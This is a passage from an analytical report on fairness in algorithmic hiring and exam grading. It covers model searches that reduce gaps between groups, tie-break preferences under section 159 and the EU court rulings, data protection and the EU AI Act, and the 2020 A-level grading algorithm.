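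An employer therefore needs evidence from outside the training data. In a healthcare example from Weerts and colleagues, one could check whether patients' past costs match their number of chronic conditions. In hiring, assessors could mark a sample of employees' work without knowing who had done it, and the employer could compare the results with managers' ratings. If managers rated women three points lower than men whose work was equally good, the employer would have a strong case for correcting the ratings. Without such evidence, the employer cannot rely on Weerts and colleagues' argument to go beyond the limits of the tie-break.

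### A tie-break between models

An employer may be able to reduce a gap between groups without first finding its cause. Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, and they can select different shares of each group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) gives an example of two models that are both right about 80% of people but affect groups differently. The employer can treat the models as tied and choose the one with the smaller gap. It then scores every candidate with that model and applies one cut-off, without using anyone's protected characteristics in the score.

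A basic search works like this:

1. Divide past records into training, comparison and final test data.
2. Decide how accurate a model must be to meet the needs of the job.
3. Train many models, changing only the random starting numbers or the sample of training records.
4. Discard any that are not accurate enough on the comparison data.
5. Choose the remaining model with the smallest gap in selection rates.
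6. Measure its accuracy and gap again on the final test data, to check that the result was not luck.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tested a version without the accuracy requirement. Each search covered up to 100 models and kept the one with the smallest gap on the comparison data. The table shows the results for Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Usefulness is the share of high earners a model finds, minus a weighted share of the other people it wrongly selects. Changes are relative to the average model in the search.

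| Type of model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest | Random numbers | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 |

The random forests became fairer and more useful, but the logistic regression lost more usefulness than it gained in fairness. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset that started with a small gap, no search reduced the gap significantly. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the final test data less than 2% of the time, little better than picking one of 100 models at random.

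Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, asked when a developer can reasonably stop. Their rule is to stop once:

value of reducing the gap × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of one more model

The developer does not know the expected reduction, so the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate a likely upper limit for it. In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, the gap between groups often varied by about 20% across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training roughly four million models cost about $165.

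### When choosing a model becomes choosing candidates

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show that a deliberate search can reduce the gap in selection rates much more than random retraining can. On German Credit and a health dataset, they could remove the whole gap while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On Adult, removing it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

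But they count any list of decisions about the people in the data as a model, whether or not training could produce it. To find the fairest list, their method starts with the most accurate decisions and changes the least certain ones. It rejects people from the favoured group who had barely been accepted and accepts people from the other group who had barely been rejected.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. The method rejects ten men who each had a 52% chance of being qualified and accepts ten women who each had a 48% chance. The gap in selection rates falls by four percentage points, while expected accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. But ten men have lost places, because of their sex, to women who were slightly less likely to be qualified. Like reject option classification, the method prefers some candidates to others because of their group, and an employer would have to justify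 that under section 159.

Retraining with different random numbers does not single anyone out in this way. Dai and colleagues found that it can still reduce the gap, though less reliably. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points of accuracy, the best 2.5% of randomly retrained models reduced the gap by 46%.

### Limits of the search

The mathematical limit on how far a search can reduce a gap applies only to very accurate models. In the example with 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women, taking 50 people from each group removes the gap. This accepts 90% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified, for a usefulness of 0.80 if both kinds of error count equally. The theorem of Laufer and colleagues implies that any model with a usefulness of 0.80 or less has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. Many real models are probably below that level, but the theorem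 does not guarantee that a developer could train the alternative.

Gains may also be smaller in practice. Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records, and they expect models trained on larger commercial datasets to vary less. Their data also did not include job performance as an outcome.

Biased outcomes are a deeper problem because a search measures accuracy against past records. If those records understate women's merit, a model that reproduces the error will look more accurate than one that corrects it. This happened in the experiment by Isley and colleagues, where the text-based models predicted the altered scores better than the models based on the 396 criteria did, but predicted the original scores worse. An employer should therefore correct its outcomes before it compares models, because otherwise a strict accuracy limit could exclude the best one.

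Employers usually see outcomes only for the people they hired, so they must estimate how accurate a model is for everyone else. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem and uses a stricter definition of a better model. An alternative model must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and must improve on at least one of these measures. An employer using this definition could not close a gap by making worse predictions about men.

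Overall selection rates can also hide gaps between groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies a vendor whose software handles hiring for many positions and concludes that each position needs its own analysis. A tool might favour men for engineering posts and women for office posts, yet select equal shares of men and women overall.

### The link to indirect discrimination

The search for a better model comes from American law, under which a firm may be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs. Indirect discrimination law supports a similar argument in Britain, because an employer has to justify a scoring tool that puts a group at a disadvantage. Under the EU test, the means of achieving the employer's aim must be "appropriate and necessary", as Weerts and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper. If another model would predict performance equally well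 with a smaller gap between groups, the employer would find it hard to argue that its current model is necessary.

This gives employers a reason to search and to record the search. Section 19 does not explicitly require them to train alternative models, so a tribunal would have to decide how much effort was reasonable, without judging in hindsight. Laufer and colleagues point out that a claimant who already has the data can almost always construct a rule that performs better on it, for example by memorising the right answers. They would count a model as a better alternative only if one could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on new applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap among them. They also advise against penalising a firm merely because it rejected a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap, since even an honest search will sometimes reject such a model.

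### What each approach asks of a rejected applicant

A man who scores 80 and narrowly misses a place would get a different explanation under each approach. After a tie-break, the employer tells him that a woman was equally qualified and that it chose her because women are under-represented. He loses an even chance of the place because of his sex, although nobody doubts his score, but he can challenge the employer on each condition of section 159.

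If the employer corrected the scores, it tells the rejected man that the woman's recorded 77 understated her merit. If the evidence for the correction is sound, he lost only an advantage that came from a faulty measure. If the evidence is unsound, he was the better candidate and lost because of his sex. The employer then cannot rely on section 159, because she was not as qualified as he was. He therefore has good reason to ask how the employer measured the bias.

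When an employer chooses between models, a rejected candidate may have no particular rival to compare himself with. Another equally accurate model might have selected him, but he had no right to be scored by it. The choice is also harder for him to question because the employer made it before considering him. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a tension in the research on equally accurate models, which offer a way to reduce unfairness between groups but can make individual results look arbitrary. The employer can at least show him the accuracy it required, the models it compared and the reason for its choice.

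The woman who scored 77 has more to lose if the employer does nothing about the bias. A tie-break only between candidates who scored exactly 80 would not apply to her, and the employer would tell her only that her score was too low.

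## Automatic preference, individual assessment and personal data

The simplest tie-break to program would automatically select the candidate from the under-represented group whenever two candidates have equal scores, without a reviewer. It is also the version most likely to be unlawful. The EU's highest court has repeatedly rejected automatic preferences, and section 159 does not let an employer have a policy of favouring a group. Adding a human check helps only if the reviewer really assesses the candidates. The reviewer also needs to know their protected characteristics, but many screening tools hide this information and data protection law restricts its use.

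### Four rulings on automatic preference

In 1990 the German city-state of Bremen passed a law that gave women priority over equally qualified men for public-sector promotions wherever women made up less than half of the staff at the relevant pay level. The parks department had to choose a section manager from two long-serving employees, Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann. Managers proposed Kalanke, and an arbitration also favoured him. The staff committee objected, and a conciliation board decided that the two were equally qualified, so the law required the post to go to Glissmann.

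The European Court of Justice held in *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995) that EU law did not allow this automatic preference for women. The court found that it was sex discrimination, and that the exception for measures that promote equal opportunity did not cover "absolute and unconditional priority" for women. It also objected that Bremen was aiming for equal numbers of men and women at every level, a result that should come from equal opportunity.

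The German court that referred the case had said that Bremen's law must allow exceptions where appropriate, although the written rule contained none. The European court still treated the preference as automatic. An employer that intends to make exceptions should therefore write them into its procedure.

North Rhine-Westphalia's law gave equally qualified women priority for promotion unless reasons specific to a male candidate "tilt the balance in his favour". Lawyers call this exception a saving clause. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, applied for a higher-grade post in 1994 and lost to a woman whom the authorities rated as equally qualified. In *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted the law on two conditions. Every equally qualified man must receive an objective assessment that considers all the criteria specific to the candidates and can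 override the preference, and those criteria must not discriminate against women.

The British and French governments had argued that a saving clause makes little difference, because it has no effect in a normal case where the man has no special reasons in his favour. The facts of *Marschall* partly support them, because officials treated the preference as automatic even though the rule had a saving clause. When Marschall objected to the decision, the district authority replied that the woman "must necessarily be promoted", since the two were equally qualified and women were under-represented. The European court left it to the German court to examine how the authorities applied the rule. An override button in a hiring tool has the same weakness if reviewers never seriously consider using it.

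In *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), 46 members of the Hesse state parliament challenged a law that set binding targets for women in public service. The European Court of Justice reduced the earlier rulings to a two-part test. A preference for women in promotion must not apply automatically and unconditionally between equally qualified candidates, and it must allow for an objective assessment of the "specific personal situations of all candidates".

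Hesse's preference applied only when the employer needed it to meet a target and no reason of greater legal weight stood against it. The state's prime minister listed five groups who could take precedence:

- people who had left public service, or not entered it after their training, because of family care;
- people who had worked part-time for the same reason and wanted to return to full-time work;
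- former temporary soldiers with at least 12 years' service;
- seriously disabled people;
- the long-term unemployed.

These reasons mostly concern fairness to the candidate rather than ability to do the job. A learned merit score would probably leave them out, so a program given only the scores and the candidates' sex could not carry out this assessment.

*Badeck* also allowed Hesse to guarantee interviews to qualified women where they were under-represented, because an interview is an opportunity to compete and not a job. A British employer whose software chooses interviewees would be taking a risk by relying on this, since UK government guidance warns that a quota for interviewing people from under-represented groups could amount to positive discrimination.

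The last of the four cases concerned how far an employer could depart from merit to favour the under-represented sex. Sweden had funded 30 professorships to increase the number of women professors. Universities had to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate from the under-represented sex, even over a better candidate, unless the difference was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. At the University of Gothenburg, a selection board ranked Leif Anderson second and Elisabet Fogelqvist third for a chair in hydrospheric science. The first choice, another woman, withdrew. Most of the board thought the remaining two differed considerably in merit, but the university's rector appointed Fogelqvist.

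The European Court of Justice, in *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), rejected the Swedish rule. Nobody could say precisely how large a difference in merit the rule allowed, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately depended on sex. The court also rejected the rule when it was restricted to a fixed number of posts. But it accepted a preference between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", provided the employer objectively assessed each candidate's situation.

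The phrase "substantially equivalent merits" is the best support in these rulings for a narrow band of scores, because it suggests that a small difference need not rule out a tie-break, although it gives no figure. An employer that sets a tolerance of one point has at least defined its limit, which Sweden did not do. The employer still has to show that people one point apart have substantially equivalent merits, and then assess them individually.

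Employers may use neutral criteria that tend to help women, such as ignoring delays caused by childcare, but *Abrahamsson* added that they must apply these criteria in a way that is transparent and open to review. An employer that cannot find out how its vendor's complex model treats a career break would struggle to show that it meets this condition.

### The force of these rulings in Britain

All four rulings still matter in Britain because they date from before the end of 2020. Under the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, British courts must generally follow European court decisions from before that date when they interpret domestic law that derives from EU law. They are not bound by later decisions, although they may take them into account.

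Cliff, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explained in 2024 that the Supreme Court and Court of Appeal may depart from an earlier European ruling where it appears right to do so, but would do this sparingly. Employment tribunals must follow such a ruling until a higher court departs from it. The government planned to make departures easier from October 2024 but withdrew the change shortly beforehand. The official text of the 2018 Act, up to date to 15 May 2026, still contains the older test.

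The European court's rulings are now useful mainly for interpreting section 159. EU law lost its priority over conflicting British legislation at the start of 2024, so a tribunal could not set the section aside merely because it allowed more than the European court would. A conflict is unlikely anyway, because Parliament drafted the section to comply with EU law.

The British rule may be stricter than the European one in one respect. In *Marschall*, the European court accepted North Rhine-Westphalia's standing policy of preferring women, subject to exceptions. Section 159 excludes employers that have a policy of treating the group more favourably, though the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* describe this more narrowly, as a ban on "automatically" favouring people. A British employer might be able to adopt a rule like North Rhine-Westphalia's if a tribunal followed the notes, but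 such a rule would probably fail under the plain words of the section, even with a saving clause.

### A required preference on company boards

EU law now requires a tie-break for some posts, rather than only permitting one. *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022) covers the boards of large listed companies. According to Hamangiu's *Achieving Gender Balance on Boards of Listed Companies in the EU*, its objectives are for the under-represented sex to hold 40% of non-executive directorships or 33% of all directorships by 30 June 2026.

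A company that falls short must compare each candidate's qualifications using clear and neutral criteria. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented sex. It may choose the other candidate only in exceptional cases, when an objective assessment identifies a reason of greater legal weight. This wording combines the saving clause from *Marschall* with the test from *Badeck*. According to EU Reporter's *Gender equality* (2025), companies must also disclose their qualification criteria on request, which would help a rejected candidate check whether there was a real tie.

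The requirement does not apply everywhere. Countries with equally effective measures can suspend the directive's procedural rules, according to *Women on Boards EU Directive*, a summary from the Maltese government.

The deadline for national laws was 28 December 2024, but countries were still at different stages when the June 2026 date arrived. Austria raised its quota for women on the supervisory boards of listed companies from 30% to 40% on 30 June, when the average share was 31.7% (Martinek, 2026, *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen*). In Cyprus, members of parliament were still examining a bill for a 33% share in September (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *One in three board seats in Cyprus could go to women*). Novinky's *Velké firmy čeká povinně více žen ve vedení* reports that the lower house in the Czech Republic has passed a bill requiring women to make up at least a third of the leadership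 of large listed companies.

A preference can do little by itself, as a Romanian example shows. In July 2026, *Gender balance reporting* from the electricity company Societatea Energetica Electrica recorded two women among its seven directors (28.6%), up from 14.3% a year earlier. The company said it was changing how it selects directors. Replacing one man with a woman would raise the share to 43%, but a tie-break can achieve this only when a seat is vacant and an equally qualified woman is a candidate.

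Women hold more board seats in EU countries with stronger measures. In 2024 they held 39.6% of seats at the largest listed companies in countries with binding quotas, 33.8% in countries with softer measures and 17% in countries that had taken no action, according to EU Reporter. These figures are weak evidence about tie-breaks, because a binding quota can override merit and the countries may differ in other ways.

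The directive does not apply in Britain, which left the EU before the directive was adopted. A company covered by the preference rule must prefer the under-represented candidate unless there is a good reason not to. A British employer can choose whether to prefer that candidate, and must justify the preference each time. Software that complied with the directive could therefore breach section 159.

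### When software becomes a policy

Section 159 does not define a policy, but an employer could build a tie-break into its software in several ways, with different risks.

| Design | What happens when candidates tie | Likely position under section 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefer | The software selects the under-represented candidate | Almost certainly a policy |
| Prefer unless overridden | The software selects that candidate, but a reviewer can reverse the result | Probably a policy, despite the resemblance to *Marschall* |
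| Always flag | The software marks under-represented candidates and a reviewer chooses | Depends on how reviewers use the flag |
| Ready to consider | The employer decides whether a preference is justified in this exercise, and a reviewer then assesses the tied candidates | Closest to the government guidance |

Code that always prefers one group is hard to defend, because nobody decides whether the preference is justified in a particular case. The tribunal in *Furlong* found that an order of appointment amounted to a policy even though staff carried it out by hand, and a program would leave even less room for judgement.

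A flag is different because it only shows the reviewer that the tie-break may be available, without giving anyone the job. But if reviewers choose the flagged candidate every time and give the flag as their only reason, the result is the same as an automatic preference. To show otherwise, the employer would need records of reviewers looking for reasons to choose someone else.

The guidance allows employers to stand ready to use the preference if they review it regularly, but software makes that review easy to forget. If an employer switches on a preference for women when they are 15% of its engineers, it will still be running when they reach 50% unless someone turns it off. A safer tool would leave the preference off by default and require a named manager to enable it separately for each exercise, with up-to-date evidence.

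### What an individual assessment requires

A reviewer first has to decide whether the candidates really are tied. This means reading their applications and any interview notes, because the reviewer can't tell from a score alone whether it is wrong. It is better to do this before seeing anyone's protected characteristics. Otherwise, a reviewer who wants to appoint a woman may be too quick to call two people equal, and one who dislikes the policy may find small differences to avoid using it.

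Next, the reviewer has to consider individual circumstances. A CV may show a two-year gap but not that the applicant was caring for a parent, so the employer may have to ask the tied candidates for more information. It should ask all of them the same questions. Some traditional reasons for preferring a man, such as age, seniority or being the family's sole earner, would defeat the purpose of the rule. North Rhine-Westphalia told the European court that promotion on these grounds put women at a disadvantage.

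The reviewer then decides whether the preference is proportionate in this case and records the reasons, including why the rejected candidate's circumstances did not change the result. This review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to choose either candidate or ask for another assessment.

Such reviews take time, which limits how wide a band can be. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, about 18 people shared the whole-number score at the cut-off. Reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take four and a half hours. A band of five points on either side contained about 180 people, and reviewing them would take 45 hours. An employer that uses a wide band to favour more people, but gives its reviewer only an afternoon, cannot plausibly claim to have assessed everyone in it individually.

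### Whether reviewers depart from recommendations

Even with enough time, people may simply accept what the software recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, reports an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. Some had no AI help, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or favoured a particular race. Without AI, or with the neutral system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

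This is strong evidence against treating human sign-off as a safeguard, because participants faced the kind of choice a tie-break involves. They showed a racial preference only after the system introduced one. Even some who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant were influenced by them. However, participants were not making real appointments, and a reviewer who has to justify each decision to a rejected candidate might take more care.

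A tool could reduce this influence by presenting tied candidates in random order without recommending one. The employer could also test its reviewers on fictional applications, recommending candidate A to some reviewers and candidate B to others. If both groups mostly chose the candidate recommended to them, the review would not be working.

The narrow tie-break that Weerts and colleagues think judges might accept would require humans to review the preferences effectively, and having a reviewer in place does not show that they do. The ICO found that many employers probably rely on automated recruitment decisions without meaningful human involvement, which suggests that ineffective review will be a common problem.

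### Protected characteristics at the moment of decision

Many employers hide names, sex and ethnicity during screening to prevent bias, but a tie-break needs some of that information later. The employer can keep candidates' declarations in a separate file that the scoring tool cannot read, and release only the relevant ones after a reviewer confirms a tie. If one of two tied applicants has left the form blank, the employer should not guess the answers from their name. The guess could be wrong, and information that reveals someone's ethnic origin is sensitive however the employer obtained it.

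UK data protection law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Preferring women is therefore simpler for an employer than preferring ethnic minority or disabled candidates, even though section 159 covers all three groups.

An employer needs a specific legal condition, as well as an ordinary lawful basis, to use special category data. Many employers rely on the equality monitoring condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 for their diversity forms, but it excludes processing for decisions about a particular person. An employer can use the answers to find out that few of its engineers are Black, but cannot rely on the same condition to choose a Black applicant in a tie.

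There are three main alternatives, each with a difficulty:

- **Explicit consent** must be a free choice, which is often doubtful when an employer asks for it. It is more plausible here if refusing costs an applicant only the possible preference.
- **Employment law** provides a condition for exercising legal rights or meeting obligations connected with employment. Section 159 permits a preference without requiring it, so it is arguable whether the condition applies.
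- **Racial and ethnic diversity at senior levels** has its own condition, but it would not cover a trainee post or most graduate recruitment.

Whichever condition it uses, the employer must tell applicants the purpose when it collects the data, much as the Judicial Appointments Commission gives notice of its preference. Many employers promise on their diversity forms that the answers will play no part in selection, and an employer that has done so cannot fairly use them to break a tie.

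### UK rules on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. The rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which would normally include rejecting a job applicant. Employers can now make such decisions more freely, as long as they inform the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

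Stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data. An employer generally needs the person's explicit consent to automate such a decision fully. Without consent, the decision must usually be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it must also meet a test of substantial public interest.

Under these rules, a program that automatically broke ties in favour of an ethnic minority would face the stricter rules, while an otherwise identical program that favoured women could comply with data protection law by providing the ordinary safeguards. Section 159 would still not permit either program, because neither involves an individual decision to use the preference.

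Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Weerts and colleagues describe the *Schufa* case, in which the European court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because it played an important role in whether a bank would lend. By the same reasoning, a learned score could count as the decision if a hiring manager nearly always followed it. The court ruled in 2023, after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

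### The EU AI Act

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024. Providers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

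These duties would help a reviewer carry out the assessment that *Marschall* and *Badeck* require, but complying with them does not make a group preference lawful. The Act's rule on sensitive data does not make one lawful either. It allows providers to use special category data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. A provider could rely on the rule to test whether a model underrates Black applicants, but the rule does not authorise an employer to look up two candidates' ethnicity and choose between them on that basis.

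The Act has banned certain practices, including most uses of emotion recognition at work, since February 2025. Its duties for high-risk hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for these tools to 2 December 2027.

The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to a British employer that recruits only in Britain. It does apply to a British vendor that sells its tool in the EU, and to an employer that uses the tool's results there. Such a vendor may find it cheaper to build one product with the required oversight features for all its customers. Its British customers would then have an override and better records, but would still have to decide in each exercise whether to use the tie-break.

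## Grading and university admission

The EU AI Act puts software that marks students' work or selects university applicants in the same high-risk category as hiring tools. An employer with one post and two equally good candidates has to turn one away, but an exam board can give two equally good students the same grade. If two scripts score 74 and the boundary for an A is 70, both students get an A.

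English exam boards use statistics about the year group's earlier results when they set grade boundaries, so the share of students at each grade changes little in a normal year. But there is no cap on top grades, as Ofqual explains, so a tie-break would serve no purpose.

A preference at the grade boundary would make the same grade mean different things for different students. Suppose a board wanted more women in physics and gave girls an A for 68 marks while boys still needed 70. No boy would lose his A, but employers and universities might then discount every girl's A, including those of girls who scored 90.

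### The law on exam boards and universities

Section 159 covers only recruitment and promotion, so it does not apply when an exam board awards grades or a university chooses students. According to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, section 96 bans exam boards from discriminating in how they decide who receives a qualification and on what terms. Section 91 sets similar rules for how universities admit and treat students.

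Section 96 also requires exam boards to make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, such as extra time. A regulator can rule out particular adjustments after considering the disadvantage to disabled candidates, the need for a qualification to be a reliable guide to what someone knows and can do, and public confidence. The duty on universities is similarly limited. The OIA's *What does the law say*, guidance from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, explains that a university need not adjust a "competence standard" but must consider adjusting how it assesses that standard. For example, a student who cannot write by hand may type an essay, but the essay has to be as good as anyone else's. The law therefore allows for unequal starting points in how students take an exam, while examiners mark everyone to one standard.

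Universities and exam boards, as well as employers, can use section 158, the general positive action rule. It has no equal-merit condition and does not ban policies of favouring a group, but the measure must be proportionate. In *R (Z) v Hackney London Borough Council* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted that a small housing charity could rely on section 158 to reserve homes for Orthodox Jewish families. The section can therefore justify a group preference even when the benefit is scarce.

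No British court appears to have decided whether a university could use section 158 to choose between equally qualified applicants by sex or race. A university would have a reasonable case if outreach had failed and the preference was small. An exam board would have a much weaker case for raising one group's grades, because this would make the qualification less reliable, and extra teaching could help the group without that effect.

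### How often another marker would give a different grade

A grade boundary is a cut-off, and an imprecise mark can put a student on the wrong side of it. Exam boards check their examiners with "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already given a "definitive" mark. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner receives, and the examiner does not know which they are.

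Examiners agree much more in some subjects than in others. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that physics examiners had a 95% chance of matching the definitive mark on a question, compared with 50% in English. Two competent examiners can disagree about an essay more easily than about a physics question, which often has one right answer.

Ofqual's 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* estimated the chance that a student's final grade is the definitive one, meaning the grade they would have received if a senior examiner had marked all their work. It was 96% in mathematics, 56% in history and 52% in combined English language and literature. These figures compare ordinary examiners with senior ones, so they do not directly show how often two ordinary examiners would disagree.

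Sherwood, in *Exam marking consistency Ofqual must publish data*, says Ofqual published these figures for 14 subjects only once, and compares a 50% chance to tossing a coin. The complaint about publication is fair, but the comparison exaggerates how unreliable the grades are, because there are several grades and a random guess would be right much less than half the time. Tes notes that students had a more than 95% chance of getting within one grade of the definitive one in every qualification Ofqual examined, and that some errors were in students' favour.

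Part of the disagreement comes from the width of the grades. Suppose examiners' marks differ from the definitive mark with a standard deviation of four, and students are spread evenly across a grade ten marks wide. About 32% of them would get a different grade from the definitive one. If the grade were 20 marks wide, only 16% would, even with equally accurate marking.

Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers checking marks after results day found errors in 38.8% of the summer 2025 exam components they examined (198,880 of 513,045). This does not show how common errors are overall, because schools usually request a review when they suspect a mistake or when a student is just below a grade boundary. A corrected mark also does not always change the grade.

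If two students score 69 and 70 on a history paper, a board may be as unable to tell which is better as an employer with two close candidates, but the board has easier remedies. A second examiner can mark every script near the grade boundary, and if doubt remains, the board can give both students the higher grade. Neither remedy requires anyone to know the students' sex or race. Lowering the boundary by a mark is less useful because students one mark below the new boundary would have the same complaint.

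### How the 2020 A-level algorithm worked

In 2020 there were no scripts to mark. The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March because of COVID-19. As Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains, students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual designed a statistical model to work this out, and the exam boards ran it:

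1. Each school estimated a grade for every student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.
2. The model took the school's past results in the subject, usually from the previous three years.
3. It adjusted them for any difference between this year's students and earlier ones in their GCSE results, from exams taken at about 16.
4. It gave out the resulting grades in rank order.
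5. The exam boards set national boundaries that kept overall results close to those of earlier years.

For each grade, the adjustment was:

predicted share = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's earlier students who got the grade, and r is the proportion of this year's students whose GCSE results could be matched. The national relationship between GCSEs and A-levels predicts that a share q of this year's students and a share p of the earlier ones would get the grade.

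Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students this year, and 10% of its earlier students got an A*. Based on GCSE results, 12% of the earlier students and 17% of this year's would be expected to get one. If the model can match 80% of this year's students to their GCSE results, the predicted share is 10 + 0.8 × (17 − 12) = 14%, or about three students. If the teachers estimated that five would get an A*, those ranked fourth and fifth would probably get an A, whatever the quality of their work. At a school where nobody had got an A* and GCSE results had not improved, even an outstanding student would probably not get one.

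Schools could not submit tied ranks because the model required a complete order. A teacher who thought two students were equally good still had to put one first, and a grade could depend on that choice. Thousands of teachers had to break ties without being given a rule for doing so.

Small classes were an exception, because a few past results don't reliably predict how the next few students will do. Where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, students received their teachers' grades. Between about five and 15 entries, the model combined the teachers' grades with its own prediction, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the class grew. The statistical reason for this was sound, but teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small classes gained, and small classes were more common at independent schools.

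Students received their results on 13 August. About 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the school's estimate, mostly by one grade. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and 2.0 points at state comprehensives. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Each student kept the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

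Some evidence supported the model's defenders. Ofqual found that the gaps between most groups of students were similar to those in earlier years, although students within each group could still have received the wrong grades. Teachers' estimates were also too high overall. Grades based on them were about half a grade above those of previous years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*.

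### What equality required in 2020

The model satisfied formal equality only in that Ofqual applied the same rules to every school. Two students of the same ability could still receive different grades because earlier students at their schools had done better or worse, whereas an exam would have judged both by their own work. Critics had pointed this out in advance. One warned, in a message among emails released to Schools Week (2021), that students would "be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that improving schools would lose out.

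A student's school is not a protected characteristic, so this was not direct discrimination. A student could have argued indirect discrimination if, for example, the model put Black students at a particular disadvantage because of the schools they attended. Because of the withdrawal, no court had to rule on the model's fairness.

Substantive equality would have required more than accuracy. A weak school's past results partly reflect the effects of poor teaching and poverty, and the model carried those effects into the next year's grades. But the task was to estimate what each student would have achieved in an exam, and exam results also reflect unequal teaching. A model that removed all the influence of unequal teaching would have awarded grades for ability the students had not had the chance to develop.

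Giving disadvantaged students preference at grade boundaries would not have solved the problem either. The student hurt most was an exceptional one at a school with poor results, who might have received a grade two below the right one, too far from the boundary for a tie-break to help. That student needed a way to submit individual evidence, such as marked coursework or a test, before the results came out.

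Using teachers' grades instead slightly changed the gaps between groups. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later Ofqual study, found signs that students at schools in the most deprived areas gained relative to other students. Grades at independent schools also rose slightly more than elsewhere.

Ofqual could correct its mistake by raising some grades without lowering any, because grades are not limited in number. Universities had a harder time because thousands more applicants now met the conditions of their offers, and the government had to lift its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine.

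### AI marking in 2026

Ofqual distinguishes AI from statistical systems that follow rules people set in advance and cannot adapt beyond them. By that definition, the 2020 grading model was not AI, so a rule that applied only to AI would not prevent a similar failure.

Ofqual's rules on marking are somewhat broader. They define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking", which rules out software as the only marker (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). In July 2026 the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, said AI could cut costs and increase accuracy elsewhere in the exam system, but that it makes mistakes and reflects biases as a marker (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

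The assessment industry is more optimistic. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* notes that human examiners get tired and drift from the standard. It describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of answers, and passed uncertain cases to people. Given the figures for English and history, it is reasonable to ask whether AI would do better than current examiners.

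High agreement is not enough, because the remaining 9% of errors could fall mostly on one group. Williamson adds that a system can match human marks while responding to different features of an answer. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence, but without further tests a board could not tell whether an opaque model had ignored the second half of an essay.

Recent evidence of a gap between groups comes from *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), which tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. At least two human raters had marked every essay, and the published data list each essay's band as low, medium or high.

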